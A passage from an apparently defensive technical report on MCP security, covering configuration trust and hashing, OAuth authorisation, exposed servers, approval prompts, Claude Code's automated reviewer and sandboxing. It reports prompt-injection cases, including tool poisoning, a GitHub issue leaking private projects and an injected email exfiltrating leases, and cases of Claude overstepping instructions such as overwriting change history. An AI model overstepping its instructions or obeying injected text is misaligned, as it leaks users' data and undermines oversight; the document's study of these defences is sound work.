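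Mindgard's *Approve Once, Exploit Forever* gives the companies' reasons. Anthropic holds that trusting a folder means trusting its contents as they change, and that developers should rely on their normal safeguards, such as reviewing each other's changes before accepting them. OpenAI also considered the project already trusted, and added that asking again after each change could tire users into approving everything. A programmer who uses several tools might get the same question from each.

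This view makes practical sense because a project is meant to change, and programmers routinely run its tests and build scripts after downloading new versions. A malicious contributor could hide code in any of those, so guarding the MCP file alone might do little to protect a programmer who is about to run the rest of the project.

Mindgard replies that users do not know they are agreeing to all this. The dialog appears while they are looking at one set of files, and it does not mention future changes or contributors. A decision made in January also covers changes made by a contractor who joins in July, or by someone using a stolen password. Immersive Labs' *Claude Code RCE Vulnerability* gives the example of a maintainer who trusts their own new project and, months later, when it has become popular, uses the agent to look at changes from strangers.

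Mindgard also doubts that code review is enough. A reviewer reading a change to forty files can easily miss one altered word in a configuration file, or may not know that the word determines which program starts. As for prompt fatigue, these files rarely change once a project is set up, so Mindgard expects most users to see no prompts in an ordinary week.

The comparison with running tests also has a limit, because opening a project in an agent feels like reading it. A careful programmer may open a project to decide whether its code is safe to run. If opening the project starts its servers, they will be running before the programmer has inspected the code.

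VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, has folder trust too, with a Restricted Mode that Microsoft's *Workspace Trust* recommends when in doubt. But according to the documentation that Mindgard quotes, it also asks the user to confirm trust in an MCP server when someone adds the server or changes its configuration. A widely used product already does what Mindgard wants, and so does Cursor, which weakens the claim that asking again is impractical.

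It is unclear how well the prompts work. Mindgard's estimate of how often they appear is plausible, but neither side gives a count from real projects or shows how often users notice a dangerous change when a prompt points it out. A new prompt may also go to a programmer who knows less about the change than the colleague who reviewed it.

The companies' case is weakest on disclosure. A vendor that believes trust covers all future contents could say so in the dialog without adding any prompts. The researchers have the better argument for asking again when one of the few files that can start a program changes, because those prompts should be rare and the possible harm is large. The companies are right that a prompt after every change to ordinary source code would be useless.

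### Hash, compare and ask again

Mindgard's remedy ties the trust decision to the content of the files approved. When the letting firm's programmer first approves the project, the agent computes a SHA-256 hash of the MCP configuration and of every file the configuration refers to. SHA-256 is a standard way to turn content of any length into a 256-bit fingerprint. In practice, nobody can produce a different file with the same fingerprint. The agent stores the hashes with the trust decision, and should keep them outside the project so that a contributor cannot replace both a file and its hash.

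At the start of each session, the agent computes the hashes again. If they match the stored ones, it starts the server without asking. If they differ, it pauses and shows the old and new text side by side, with the name of the person who made the change. For example, the programmer might learn that a contractor has replaced the database search with a program nobody has mentioned. If the programmer approves, the agent stores the new hash. Otherwise, it does not start that server.

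Showing the difference matters because the hash reveals only that something changed. Without the old text next to the new, the programmer would have to reread the whole configuration and might just click "allow" instead. The contributor's name is less helpful than it seems, since a thief may be using a colleague's account.

OpenAI has adopted much of this for hooks. Datadog reports that, for hooks not centrally managed by an organisation, Codex 0.129.0 began to hash each definition and skip any new or changed hook until the user had reviewed it. Version 0.131.0 added a full review screen at start-up. OpenAI evidently considers some repeated prompts worthwhile, although it had raised the risk of fatigue in its answer to Mindgard.

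The protection has two gaps. Codex hashes a hook's definition but not the scripts it refers to, so a contributor can change a script without changing the hash. When Datadog published its findings in August, Codex also had no second review for a project's MCP servers. A server could start as soon as the user trusted the folder, before they had typed anything.

A complete list of what to hash is hard to draw up. Datadog found that a project's settings could change where Claude Code looked for the Git program, making it run a substitute from the project folder. A reviewer who checked only the hooks and the MCP file would have missed this. In November, Anthropic changed Claude Code on Windows to ignore some locations that allow this substitution. Many other settings can affect which program runs, and Datadog concludes that a list of the dangerous ones will always be incomplete.

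Some programs are not in the project. If a configuration tells the agent to download the latest version of a package, the program can change every week while the configuration and its hash stay the same. The remedy, as for any local server, is to name an exact version and hash the package. A sandbox also helps because it limits what the server can reach even if the comparison misses a change.

Comparison can also protect unattended runs. A build server has no one present to approve a difference, but it can stop the run when it finds one. The administrator then reviews the change and updates the approved hash, which is stored where contributors cannot edit it. Claude Code has had a similar rule for one file since 9 November. If an operator supplies a settings file for sessions that users start remotely and that file changes, no new session starts until someone restarts the program.

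### Changes on the server's side

For a remote server such as the letting firm's email server, a hash of the firm's own configuration stays the same even when the vendor replaces the whole program. The agent would compare the hashes at each start, find no difference and connect.

In the 2025 WhatsApp demonstration that NSA describes, researchers switched the tool description after installation, exploiting the gap between what a user approves and what a server later supplies. The missing safeguard was a check of the description each time the server supplied it.

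Even a hash of the server's program may not reveal such a switch. A programmer can write both descriptions into the program from the start, along with a counter that determines which one it sends, so the file on disk never changes. Only someone who read the code closely before installing it would have a chance of noticing.

To detect later changes, the firm's host can compute a hash of each tool definition when the firm approves the email server, covering the name, description, input format and annotations. The host should convert each definition to a standard form first, so that reordered fields do not look like a change. It then recomputes the hashes every time it receives the tool list. If a definition has changed, the host withholds that tool from the model until someone has compared the old and new text. The firm can keep using the other tools in the meantime.

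The comparison has to happen before the model reads the new definition, because tool poisoning can work even if nobody calls the poisoned tool. It also has to continue during a session, because MCP lets a server announce that its tools have changed, and Claude Code then fetches the new list. A check only at start-up would miss a later change.

This method would have exposed the switch in the WhatsApp demonstration. It would also show the letting firm that the email server had added a tool, or that the vendor had relabelled one as read-only. It would raise some false alarms, since vendors also correct spelling and improve descriptions. A server may offer different tools to different accounts, so the firm needs to store a separate approved list for each account.

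A matching hash shows only that the definition is the one the firm approved, and that definition may have included a malicious description from the start. The vendor can also change what a tool does without changing its definition. For example, `send_email` could begin sending a copy of every message to another address, and all the hashes would still match. The check also doesn't cover the results of a tool call, which are different each time and may contain a prompt injection.

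The NSA recommends adding digital signatures to sensitive MCP messages. A signature lets the recipient confirm who sent a message and that nobody altered it on the way. Signatures would help against an attacker interfering with the connection between the firm and its vendor, but not against a dishonest vendor, who can sign a malicious definition. If the vendor changes the program behind an unchanged definition, the firm's main protection is the email provider's limit on the server's access to the mailbox.

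## Granting access to accounts

The email provider can limit what the email server does because the server never has the manager's password. If the manager had typed the password into the server, the vendor's program could do anything in the mailbox that the manager can. To stop it, the manager would have to change the password, which would also cut off the manager's phone and every other program that uses that password.

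With OAuth, the manager logs in only at the provider. The provider then gives the server an access token, a credential that permits certain actions for a limited time. The provider can cancel that token without affecting anything else.

MCP uses the same standard for the connection between an assistant and a remote server. Suppose the letting firm moves its leases to an online file store and replaces its local document server with a remote one run by the file store's vendor. The assistant's MCP client asks an authorisation server for a token. The authorisation server logs the manager in and issues the token, which the client then presents to the document server. The document server holds the files and checks the token.

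One company may run both the authorisation server and the document server, but Dissanayaka (2026), in *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization*, blames many mistakes on treating them as one. The authorisation server establishes who the user is and what access they granted. The document server must still check that the token is valid there and that its own rules allow the call.

### From the first request to a token

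The assistant has never contacted the new document server, so the client sends its first request without a token. The server rejects the request and returns the address of a metadata document that lists the authorisation servers it uses. The client picks one and fetches that server's own metadata, which gives the addresses for logging in and obtaining tokens. Model Context Protocol's November 2025 specification already required these steps. Because the client finds the login address this way, users don't have to guess it or paste it in from an email.

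All these addresses come from a server that the client has no reason to trust yet. A malicious server could point the client at machines inside a company's network. The Model Context Protocol's security guidance therefore recommends that clients require encrypted connections and refuse private network addresses.

The client then identifies itself to the authorisation server and opens the login page in the manager's browser. Its request includes several values used in later checks.

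| Value in the request | What it does | What could happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Redirect address | Says where the browser should take the result; the authorisation server compares it with the addresses on record for that client | An outsider could have the result sent to their own site |
| Scope | Names the permissions requested, such as `files:read` | The client could receive more access than it needs |
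| `resource` | Gives the address of the document server | A different server might accept the token |
| `state` | A random value that must come back unchanged | An outsider could slip the result of another login into the client |
| PKCE challenge | A hash of a secret that the client keeps for now | Anyone who intercepted the result could exchange it for a token |

The manager logs in and sees a page that names the assistant and the access it requests. If the manager agrees, the browser returns to the client with an authorisation code. A code is used instead of a token at this stage because it travels through the browser, where another program might read it.

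The client sends the code directly to the authorisation server, together with the secret from which it derived the PKCE (Proof Key for Code Exchange) challenge. The authorisation server hashes the secret and compares the result with the challenge it received earlier. A thief who has only the code cannot supply the secret. Desktop programs need this protection because anyone with a copy of the program could extract a permanent password stored in it. If an authorisation server's metadata does not mention PKCE, the client must refuse to continue.

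The authorisation server then issues the access token. It may also issue a refresh token, which the client can exchange for new access tokens without the manager having to log in again. Access tokens should expire quickly, so a stolen one soon becomes useless. Refresh tokens need more careful storage, and the authorisation server must keep replacing those it issues to desktop clients.

From then on, the client attaches the access token to every request. The document server must check each time that the token is valid, has not expired and lists that server as its intended recipient, or audience. It should reject a token for the firm's calendar even if the same authorisation server issued it. It also checks the token's scope. If the manager later asks the assistant to upload a lease, the server can refuse and identify the missing permission. The client can then send the manager back to the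 consent page.

The document server cannot use these checks to determine whether the manager wants a particular file opened. As Dissanayaka points out, the user gives consent once under OAuth, and the assistant may then make hundreds of calls that the user never anticipated.

### What the July 2026 rules add

OAuth developed for services that each dealt with many client programs. Tigera's *MCP's Auth Hardening* explains that MCP reverses this, since one assistant may deal with a dozen authorisation servers, many of which it discovered while running. In a mix-up attack, a malicious server tries to make the client hand over a code that an honest server issued. PKCE does not prevent this, because the client sends the PKCE secret to the malicious server along with the code.

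The remedy in Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) is to check which authorisation server, or issuer, produced the response. Before opening the browser, the client records the issuer's identifier from the metadata. The authorisation server puts its own identifier in the response's `iss` field. The client must compare the two character by character before it sends the code anywhere, and stop if they differ.

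The client must reject a response that lacks `iss` if the authorisation server's metadata states that the server includes it. If the metadata doesn't state this, the client proceeds without `iss`. The specification only recommends that authorisation servers send the field, so the check doesn't protect users of servers that omit it. The maintainers expect to make the field mandatory in a later version.

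Some credentials identify the client program itself. The client must store these under the identifier of the authorisation server that issued them and must never present them to a different one. If the document server's metadata changes to name a new authorisation server, the client must register again or, if an administrator set up the credentials by hand, should report an error. Without these rules, whoever changed the metadata could collect credentials meant for another server.

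The largest change is in how an unfamiliar client identifies itself. Under dynamic client registration, the client sends the authorisation server a description of itself and receives an identifier. This lets any assistant connect to any server, but GitLab's *Implement Client ID Metadata Documents (CIMD) for MCP Authorization (SEP-991)* says that the authorisation server has to keep an ever-growing list of clients and trust each client's description of itself.

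Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, ran full tests on 119 servers that offered dynamic registration and found a flaw in how 96.6% of them handled it. Some let an anonymous stranger register any redirect address, including one that would send a user's authorisation code to that stranger.

The July version deprecates dynamic registration in favour of client metadata documents. The assistant's developer publishes a short file on its own website, giving the program's name and permitted redirect addresses. The file's web address is the client's identifier. Under Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration*, the authorisation server must confirm that the identifier inside the file matches the file's address and that the requested redirect address is on the list. The Model Context Protocol proposal bases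 trust in the client on the developer's domain, where an impostor cannot publish a file.

A desktop assistant usually receives the code at a local address on the manager's own computer, but the file can't prove which program is listening there. Malware on the same computer could present the real assistant's file, and the consent page would show the real assistant's name. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires authorisation servers to show where the code will be sent and recommends an extra warning for clients that use only local addresses. These measures won't help the manager much, because the real assistant uses the same kind of address.

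Dynamic registration will remain in use for some time. Zhou and colleagues found it on 1,118 of the 2,428 OAuth servers in their survey, and the maintainers are keeping it for compatibility until a future version removes it. Its replacement is also not yet a general internet standard. The draft from the IETF (2026), which standardises internet protocols, expires on 6 May 2027 unless a newer draft replaces it.

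### Servers that do not use the flow

Authorisation is optional in MCP, so all of this applies only to servers that implement it. A remote server can accept requests from anyone who finds its address and still conform to the protocol.

Local servers normally skip the flow. Under the specification, they should take credentials from their environment, the set of named values a program receives when it starts. The firm's original document server needed no credential because it opened the leases with the manager's file permissions. If a local server had to search the online file store, the manager would typically create an API key in the store's settings, and the host would supply the key at start-up.

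Using an API key is simpler and removes the risks of redirects and intercepted codes. But it also removes the consent page and the issuer check, and the key may work until someone deletes it. Other programs may also be able to read the key, and the build-server demonstration described earlier sent out this kind of value. A firm that uses an API key should limit the key's permissions when creating it and set an expiry date if the service offers one.

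### When a proxy reuses consent

Many remote servers fetch the data for their tools from another service instead of holding it themselves. Of the 119 servers that Zhou and colleagues tested, 81 were proxies, meaning that they connected to another service with its own login. If the letting firm had chosen a document server from a separate company, the manager would have given two permissions, one for the assistant to use the proxy and one for the proxy to use the file store.

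The proxy may use a single fixed identifier with the file store, whichever assistant is behind a request. Once the manager has approved that identifier, the file store may record the approval in a browser cookie and skip its consent page next time. If the proxy also lets unknown clients register themselves, a stranger's client can use the manager's earlier approval to reach the files as the manager, which makes the proxy a confused deputy.

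The Model Context Protocol guidance requires a proxy to get the user's consent for each client. The proxy must record which clients each user has approved and check that record before it contacts the third-party service. Its own consent page must name the client, list the permissions and show the redirect address. The proxy must also wait for the user's approval before setting the cookie that records it. If it sets the cookie when the page loads, an attacker can bypass the consent page.

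Moving away from dynamic registration makes the problem less common but does not fix proxies that still support it. Proxies can also lose other protections between the two logins. Zhou and colleagues describe servers that required PKCE from the assistant but omitted it from their own request to the service behind them.

### Passing a token to another service

The specification forbids token passthrough, in which a proxy avoids the second login by forwarding the assistant's token to the file store. Passthrough works only if the file store accepts a token meant for the proxy, or the proxy accepts one meant for the file store. In either case, a token stolen from one service can be used at another.

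Passthrough also makes the records less reliable. The proxy may be unable to tell which client sent a request, and the file store's log may attribute the request to the wrong program, which would mislead someone investigating a missing lease. A client can also send the same token directly to the file store, which may bypass the limits the proxy places on its users.

To fix this, the proxy must refuse any token that does not name it as the audience, and it must obtain a separate token for its own requests to the file store. Since June 2025, MCP has required clients to name the intended server, but the name affects the token only if the authorisation server supports the feature. Clients must send the name even if it does not.

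Even with separate tokens, the proxy still poses a risk. It holds a token for the file store, and probably one for each of its other customers, so the firm depends on how well the proxy's operator protects those tokens.

### Grants broader than the task

An assistant can end up with too much access even when every check in the flow succeeds. The NSA blamed blanket permissions in its account of the GitHub server. In May 2025, the security company Invariant Labs demonstrated how an outsider could exploit them. Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* (2026) summarises the demonstration.

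Anyone can file an issue (a note about a bug or a request) on a public GitHub project. Researchers put a prompt injection in such an issue. When an AI agent read the issue through the GitHub server, its response disclosed information about the user's other projects, including private ones. The server was genuine, and the user had granted the agent the access it used.

The task concerned one public project, but the access granted covered every project the user could open. Limiting access to the public project would have prevented the injection from disclosing anything private. This safeguard works even if the model fails to recognise the injection, so it is more dependable than hoping for a better model.

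MCP clients begin with a few low-risk permissions and ask for more when a call needs them. But if the server does not specify which permissions a request needs, the client asks for all those on the server's published list. The maintainers argue that a general-purpose client cannot determine what each permission is for, so the user should decide on the consent page. That is reasonable when the list is short. Under the guidance, servers should publish only a minimal set, and publishing every permission is listed as a common mistake.

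Permissions accumulate. When a client requests a new one, it also requests its earlier ones again so that the new token includes them. A manager who allows one upload in March may therefore have an assistant that can still upload files in November.

A permission such as `files:read` usually specifies a kind of action, not which files it covers. The letting firm can restrict it to the leases only if the file store supports this. If it doesn't, the firm can create a separate account that can open only the leases folder, and log in with that account when it connects the assistant. The assistant then cannot open the bank details, whatever the model writes.

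### Why a state handle is not proof of identity

Now that sessions are gone, a handle such as `draft_8f2k` identifies the draft a client is requesting, but does not show that the person asking is entitled to see it.

Suppose another customer of the firm's email vendor, who has a valid token, obtains that handle. If the server checks the token but then looks up the draft by its handle alone, it will give that customer the firm's draft. The guidance from Model Context Protocol recommends storing each item under both the handle and the user's identity, and taking that identity from the verified token, never from anything the client writes. The server would then find no draft matching the other customer's request.

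Long random handles are hard to guess, and expiry dates limit how long a stolen one works. Neither replaces the ownership check, because handles leak more easily than the old session identifiers did. For example, an injected instruction could make the model send a handle to another server. Backslash Security's warning that whoever has the string can now gain access applies only to servers that omit the ownership check.

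A server without authorisation cannot make the check, because it has no verified user to attach the draft to. Anyone who has the handle can access the draft, so such a server should not keep anything private between calls.

Similar care applies when a server pauses a task to ask the user a question. The server can send the client data recording the task's progress, which the client returns with the answer. A dishonest client could alter this data, so the server has to verify that it comes back unchanged, for instance by attaching a cryptographic signature before sending it.

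### Does the revision harden authorisation?

The maintainers present six of the changes as authorisation hardening. Model Context Protocol (2026), announcing the release candidate in May, says the issuer check takes little effort and defends against an attack suited to MCP's pattern of one client and many servers. That check and the rule on stored credentials prevent particular kinds of theft. The other four changes mostly help connections work properly. One, for example, has desktop programs identify themselves as such, so that authorisation servers stop rejecting their local redirect addresses.

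*Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) finds nothing fundamentally new in the six, which it describes as established OAuth practice that MCP now spells out. Descope, which sells identity software, describes the specification as deliberately minimal because it defines what an authorisation server must expose but not how to deliver it.

Zavodchik, Fogel and Meiri, researchers at the internet security company Akamai, are more worried. In *The New MCP Specification*, they credit the revision with eliminating session theft and unexpected prompts sent by servers, but argue that it leaves developers to build critical security boundaries themselves, with handles as the main example. They also fear that a carelessly written server will trust whatever a client writes about itself in a request's `_meta` block, such as a claim to be an administrator, and that developers will copy secrets into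 message headers that every intermediary can read.

The article predates the revision's final release and ends by recommending Akamai's products. It also overstates the change when it says the revision forces a move to strict OAuth 2.1 and PKCE. The November 2025 version already required both for servers that used authorisation, and neither version requires a server to use authorisation.

The Akamai researchers are right that the work has shifted to server developers. The issuer check belongs in the client, and the official development kits can supply it to many products at once. The maintainers now also require a matching test in their conformance suite before a proposed change of this kind becomes final. But checking whether a draft belongs to the person requesting it depends on how each server stores its data. A shared kit is limited help there, so thousands of server developers have to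 get the check right separately.

Developers have a poor record so far. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 servers and found at least one authentication flaw in each, 325 in total. The sample probably leaves out some of the best-protected servers, because the researchers had to exclude 316 with strict company access controls. The tests also came before the July release. But many of the flaws broke rules that already existed, which is a reason to be cautious about giving the same developers more to do.

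The revision strengthens authorisation for clients and authorisation servers that adopt it, but it also makes the safety of stored work depend more on the individual server. If a vendor says it supports the July version, the letting firm should still ask how the vendor ties each handle to a user.

### How many servers are exposed

Censys, which scans the public internet, found 12,520 MCP services at 8,758 internet addresses on 28 April 2026. Of these, 11,379 listed at least one tool without requiring a login. Censys's count had passed 21,000 by 6 May, but it had only begun looking four days before the April count, so much of the rise probably came from finding services that already existed.

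This shows that a great many servers let anyone see which tools they offer. Censys reasons that proper use of MCP's OAuth rules would have kept its scanner out. But it never tried to run a tool, so it could not tell whether the tools worked or whether they required another credential, such as a key for each call.

The count also doesn't measure what a stranger could reach. Censys put 687 services in a category for controlling computers, which includes running commands, but it categorised them by matching tool names. About 43% of all the services had the same set of tools as at least one other, which suggests that many were copies of common templates. One server that seemed to expose many of a company's API keys was most likely a decoy for attackers or a test with invented data.

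The Censys figure also cannot show what share of MCP servers lack authentication, because a server that blocked the scanner would not appear in the total. Zhou and colleagues came closer to measuring that share by sorting 7,973 live remote servers. They found that 40.55% exposed their tools with no authentication, 29% used fixed tokens or API keys, and 30.45% used OAuth. Their sample covered only servers that internet search engines had found, not those inside company networks.

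*Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) reports a more alarming figure from July, when 380 of 414 tested servers (91.8%) had no OAuth. This is a different measure, because a server without OAuth may still require a fixed key. By the same measure, the figure for Zhou and colleagues' survey would be about 70%. Many of these servers are also short-lived, perhaps because many are experiments. Of the 464 that Padilla confirmed in one round of measurement, 41.6% were gone three days later.

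When Zhou and colleagues checked a random sample of the servers without authentication, most were tests or demonstrations with no sensitive data that they could see. One was a real customer database that a company had meant to keep internal. Anyone who could connect to it could query more than 5,000 records, with names, phone numbers and home or business addresses. The percentages don't show whether a particular server is exposed in this way. The way to find out is to try a harmless tool call from outside without a credential, since a public tool list doesn't show whether the server will accept such a call.

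## Asking the user before a tool runs

Even after the letting firm has connected its servers and granted them access, the host can ask the manager before each tool call. The Model Context Protocol specification recommends this but doesn't require it. Applications should make clear which tools the model can use, show when one runs, and ask the user to confirm operations, especially sensitive ones. Clients should also display a tool's inputs before sending them, so the user has a chance to spot private data that would leave the firm.

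How much of this an approval prompt achieves depends on what the developer puts in it.

### What a prompt needs to show

Suppose the firm had let the assistant send email directly instead of limiting it to drafts. The manager asks it to tell a tenant when the lease on 14 Mill Lane ends. A prompt injection in the morning's post has led the model to attach a file of all the firm's leases and copy in a stranger. Two hosts might present the same email like this:

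| | Poor prompt | Good prompt |
|---|---|---|
| What the manager asked for | Not shown | "Email the tenant at 14 Mill Lane the date the lease ends" |
| Tool and server | "Use `send_email`?" | `send_email`, on the server the firm has labelled "Office mailbox" |
| Destination | Not shown | The tenant's address, and a second address the firm has never written to |
| Arguments | The first line of the message | The whole message and one attachment, `all-leases.pdf` |
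| Effect | "Sends a message" | Sends 38 leases outside the firm, with no way to recall them |
| Duration | "Always allow" is the highlighted button | This message only |

The poor prompt is accurate but gives the manager no reason to refuse. The host has to build the good prompt from its own records and the call itself. It can't rely on the server's annotations to describe the call's effect, or on the model's summary, which the injection may also have influenced.

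The duration of a permission is easy to get wrong. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tried five commercial agents in May and June. In Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop assistant for office work, they found no way within the app to withdraw access to a folder, and an old session still had its access when they reopened it. In the Claude chatbot, a tool set to "Needs approval" sometimes ran without a prompt because an automated reviewer had approved the call. One such call created an email draft. Buyers should therefore test what a setting does before relying on its name.

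A fuller prompt seems to help. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) gave each of 80 volunteers one of four kinds of prompt and 12 requests to judge, half of which broke a restriction the user had set at the start.

| What the prompt showed | Forbidden requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
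| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's restriction and a log of earlier steps as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

The log matters because a call can look harmless on its own. In one scenario, the user allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent later fills `report.csv` with raw invoice rows and asks to send it to the auditor, an approved recipient. The user could not tell from the call's arguments alone that the file contains raw rows.

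Only 20 people used each kind of prompt, so the gap between the last two rows could be due to chance. Even with the best prompt, volunteers approved almost a quarter of the forbidden requests, although half of all requests were forbidden and they had good reason to be alert. The consequence statement made no difference where the violation depended on a chain of several steps. A prompt also protects the user only if the system then does what the prompt displayed, and Hossain and colleagues note that this does not always happen.

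### What seven clients displayed

Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection*, compared seven host applications, which they call clients, in November 2025. They connected each one to a server with poisoned tool definitions and tried four attacks, which aimed to read private files, log the user's activity, create a phishing link and run a remote script.

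Two of their criteria concern approval. The first, static validation, is whether the client checks a tool definition for suspicious content before accepting it. The second is how much of a call's arguments the user can see. This is "high" if the client displays every value prominently, "partial" if the user has to scroll to see some of them, and "low" if the client hides values, cuts them off or makes the user scroll a long way.

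| Client | Checks definitions | Arguments visible | Attacks that fully succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Desktop | No | Partial | 0 of 4 |
| Cursor | No | Low | 4 of 4 |
| Cline | Partial | High | 1 of 4 |
| Continue | No | Partial | 0 of 4 |
| Gemini CLI | Partial | Partial | 0 of 4 |
| Claude Code | No | Partial | 0 of 4 |
| Langflow | No | Low | 0 of 4 |

No client checked definitions thoroughly, and five did not check them at all. Only Cline scored "high" for visibility, but that score is doubtful because Huang and colleagues write elsewhere that both Cline and Claude Desktop made users scroll sideways to read long values. One of the attacks relied on this. The poisoned tool had an extra text field where the model could copy private files, beyond the visible edge of the prompt. A user who clicked "approve" without scrolling would have sent the files without seeing them. The remedies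 are to show every value in full and to keep private files out of the assistant's reach.

The last column is weaker evidence about the clients than it seems. Claude Desktop and Continue blocked attacks mostly because the model refused to carry them out, and most of the products were running the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Cursor's default setting used several models, so the test cannot separate Cursor's weaknesses from those of the models. All seven versions are now more than a year old, so a firm choosing a host today should repeat the visibility test itself, by giving a harmless tool a very long argument and checking whether the end of it appears.

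### How carefully people read prompts

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that Claude Code users accept 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports 97%.

Those rates do not prove that users are careless. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, a perfectly attentive user approves 99.9% of requests. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents to them, which is better evidence that they pay attention, though they may reject plans for design reasons that have little to do with safety.

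The most direct evidence comes from an experiment that Anthropic commissioned, in which 1,053 paid professional testers did coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The share was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, though some of that decline may reflect who reached the later prompts, since people who click quickly see more of them. The testers also had no files of their own to lose, and Anthropic was arguing for a product that replaces approval prompts. Even so, careful users on real projects could refuse several times as often and still miss most of the dangerous commands.

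People also switch prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and counts user review as a contributing factor in 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had set the agent to approve everything, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt was uninformative, typically because it showed a command but not how the command would affect the files.

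### A day of prompts

In an invented but plausible case, a programmer gets 120 prompts a day and spends ten seconds on each, or 20 minutes in total. If one in 1,000 is harmful, the programmer meets one about every eight working days, after approving roughly a thousand harmless ones.

Over a year of 240 working days, the programmer would spend 80 hours reading prompts and see about 29 harmful requests. If the programmer caught 13.6% of them, as the testers did, he or she would stop four and approve 25.

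Better prompts would improve that rate, but they take longer to read. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers spent 33 seconds on the most effective prompt. At that pace, 120 prompts a day would take over an hour. Few people would keep that up, so a detailed prompt is practical only if something else handles most of the calls.

One way to do that is to use a sandbox. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that sandboxing cut prompts by 84% in the company's internal use. The same cut in this example would leave about 19 prompts a day, or just over three minutes at ten seconds each. The other 101 actions would run without anyone seeing them first. If harmful requests were spread evenly across all the actions, 84% of the harmful ones would also run unseen, and the sandbox would have to contain them.

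### Standing rules

A standing rule allows or blocks a class of tool calls in advance. For example, a user might always allow the assistant to search the leases but never allow it to create a forwarding rule. The user can think about the rule once, when no task is waiting, and software then applies it the same way to every such call.

People find such rules hard to write. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an assistant through a simulated day. The assistant attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved actions one at a time. For a second group, a model let some actions through and referred the rest to the user. The third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money,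 sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information.

The rule-setters did worst, blocking about 40% of the unrequested actions, compared with 60% for the group that approved each action and 54% for the group with automated review. The difference between the rule-setters and the automated-review group was not statistically reliable after correction. The rule-setters had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision, and when prompted they approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions. Every attempt to read private information that day was unrequested, so choosing "never" for that category would have blocked nothing they had requested, but only 10 of the 35 rule-setters chose it.

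The simulation involved no real money or data, and some of the unrequested actions, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight, may have been welcome. It still shows that "ask" is not a cautious middle option if the user approves most requests. People in all three groups felt they had a high degree of control.

Programmers tend to make the opposite mistake and write rules that allow too much. According to Anthropic, nearly half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule allowing some shell commands by June 2026, and many of those rules covered every program in a language such as Python. A rule like that allows almost anything, because a Python program can delete files or send them to another computer.

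Narrower approval rules are safer. According to Yan, ConLeash, the system tested in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), reuses an approval only within set limits on the tool and its arguments. With such a rule, the letting firm could allow email to its own solicitor and still get a prompt for any new address.

### Automated review

In automated review, a second model checks each call in place of the user. It can read every argument in full without tiring. In August, Anthropic made its version, auto mode, the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. In October, it announced the same default for most of its other apps on those plans, so an office manager may now see few or no prompts. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a project's own settings file cannot turn auto mode on.

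Claude Code first allows actions that it classifies as safe, such as reading files and editing those inside the project. A quick check then flags any remaining actions that might be dangerous, and a slower check reviews those. The reviewing model receives the user's messages and the proposed calls. Anthropic withholds tool results from it because they may contain prompt injections, and the working model's explanations because they might persuade it to make a bad decision.

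In Anthropic's March tests, auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped its instructions. In the cases it missed, the reviewer usually identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. For example, a request to "clean up" a set of changes does not authorise the agent to overwrite their history.

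Auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the tester experiment. At that rate, the invented year above would have about three harmful actions instead of 25, but auto mode would also wrongly block an action roughly every two days. Claude normally looks for a safer way to do the task after a block, so most of these mistaken blocks would cause little delay.

Anthropic also commissioned an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to test prompt injection with 720 attempts against each model. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with no reviewer, so these results show little about what the reviewer adds. The effect of review is clearer for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, where 19.03% of attempts succeeded without review and 5.83% succeeded with OpenAI's own automated reviewer. This suggests that review stopped about two-thirds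 of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded.

Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI security, would like more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results. One outside test, *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), gave Claude Code deliberately ambiguous requests before Anthropic's summer improvements. Yan reports that automated review in this test missed some actions that went too far.

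Automated review is weakest when the harmful instruction comes from the user. In an internal Anthropic exercise in February, a researcher tricked an employee into pasting a prompt that included a step to send out cloud credentials. Claude completed the theft in 24 of 25 runs. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* explains that a reviewer that compares actions with the user's wishes has little reason to block such a request. The missing safeguard was a limit on which files Claude could read and where it could send data. Anthropic has since designed auto mode never to approve a category of actions that includes sending secrets outside.

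### Sandboxing

Claude Code's sandbox lets shell commands change files only in the project folder and connect only to approved internet addresses. Claude Code asks the user when a command needs to go beyond those limits. Anthropic points out that both limits are necessary. Without the network limit, a hijacked agent could send out any file it can read. If it could also change files outside the project folder, it could alter the system to escape the sandbox and reach the network.

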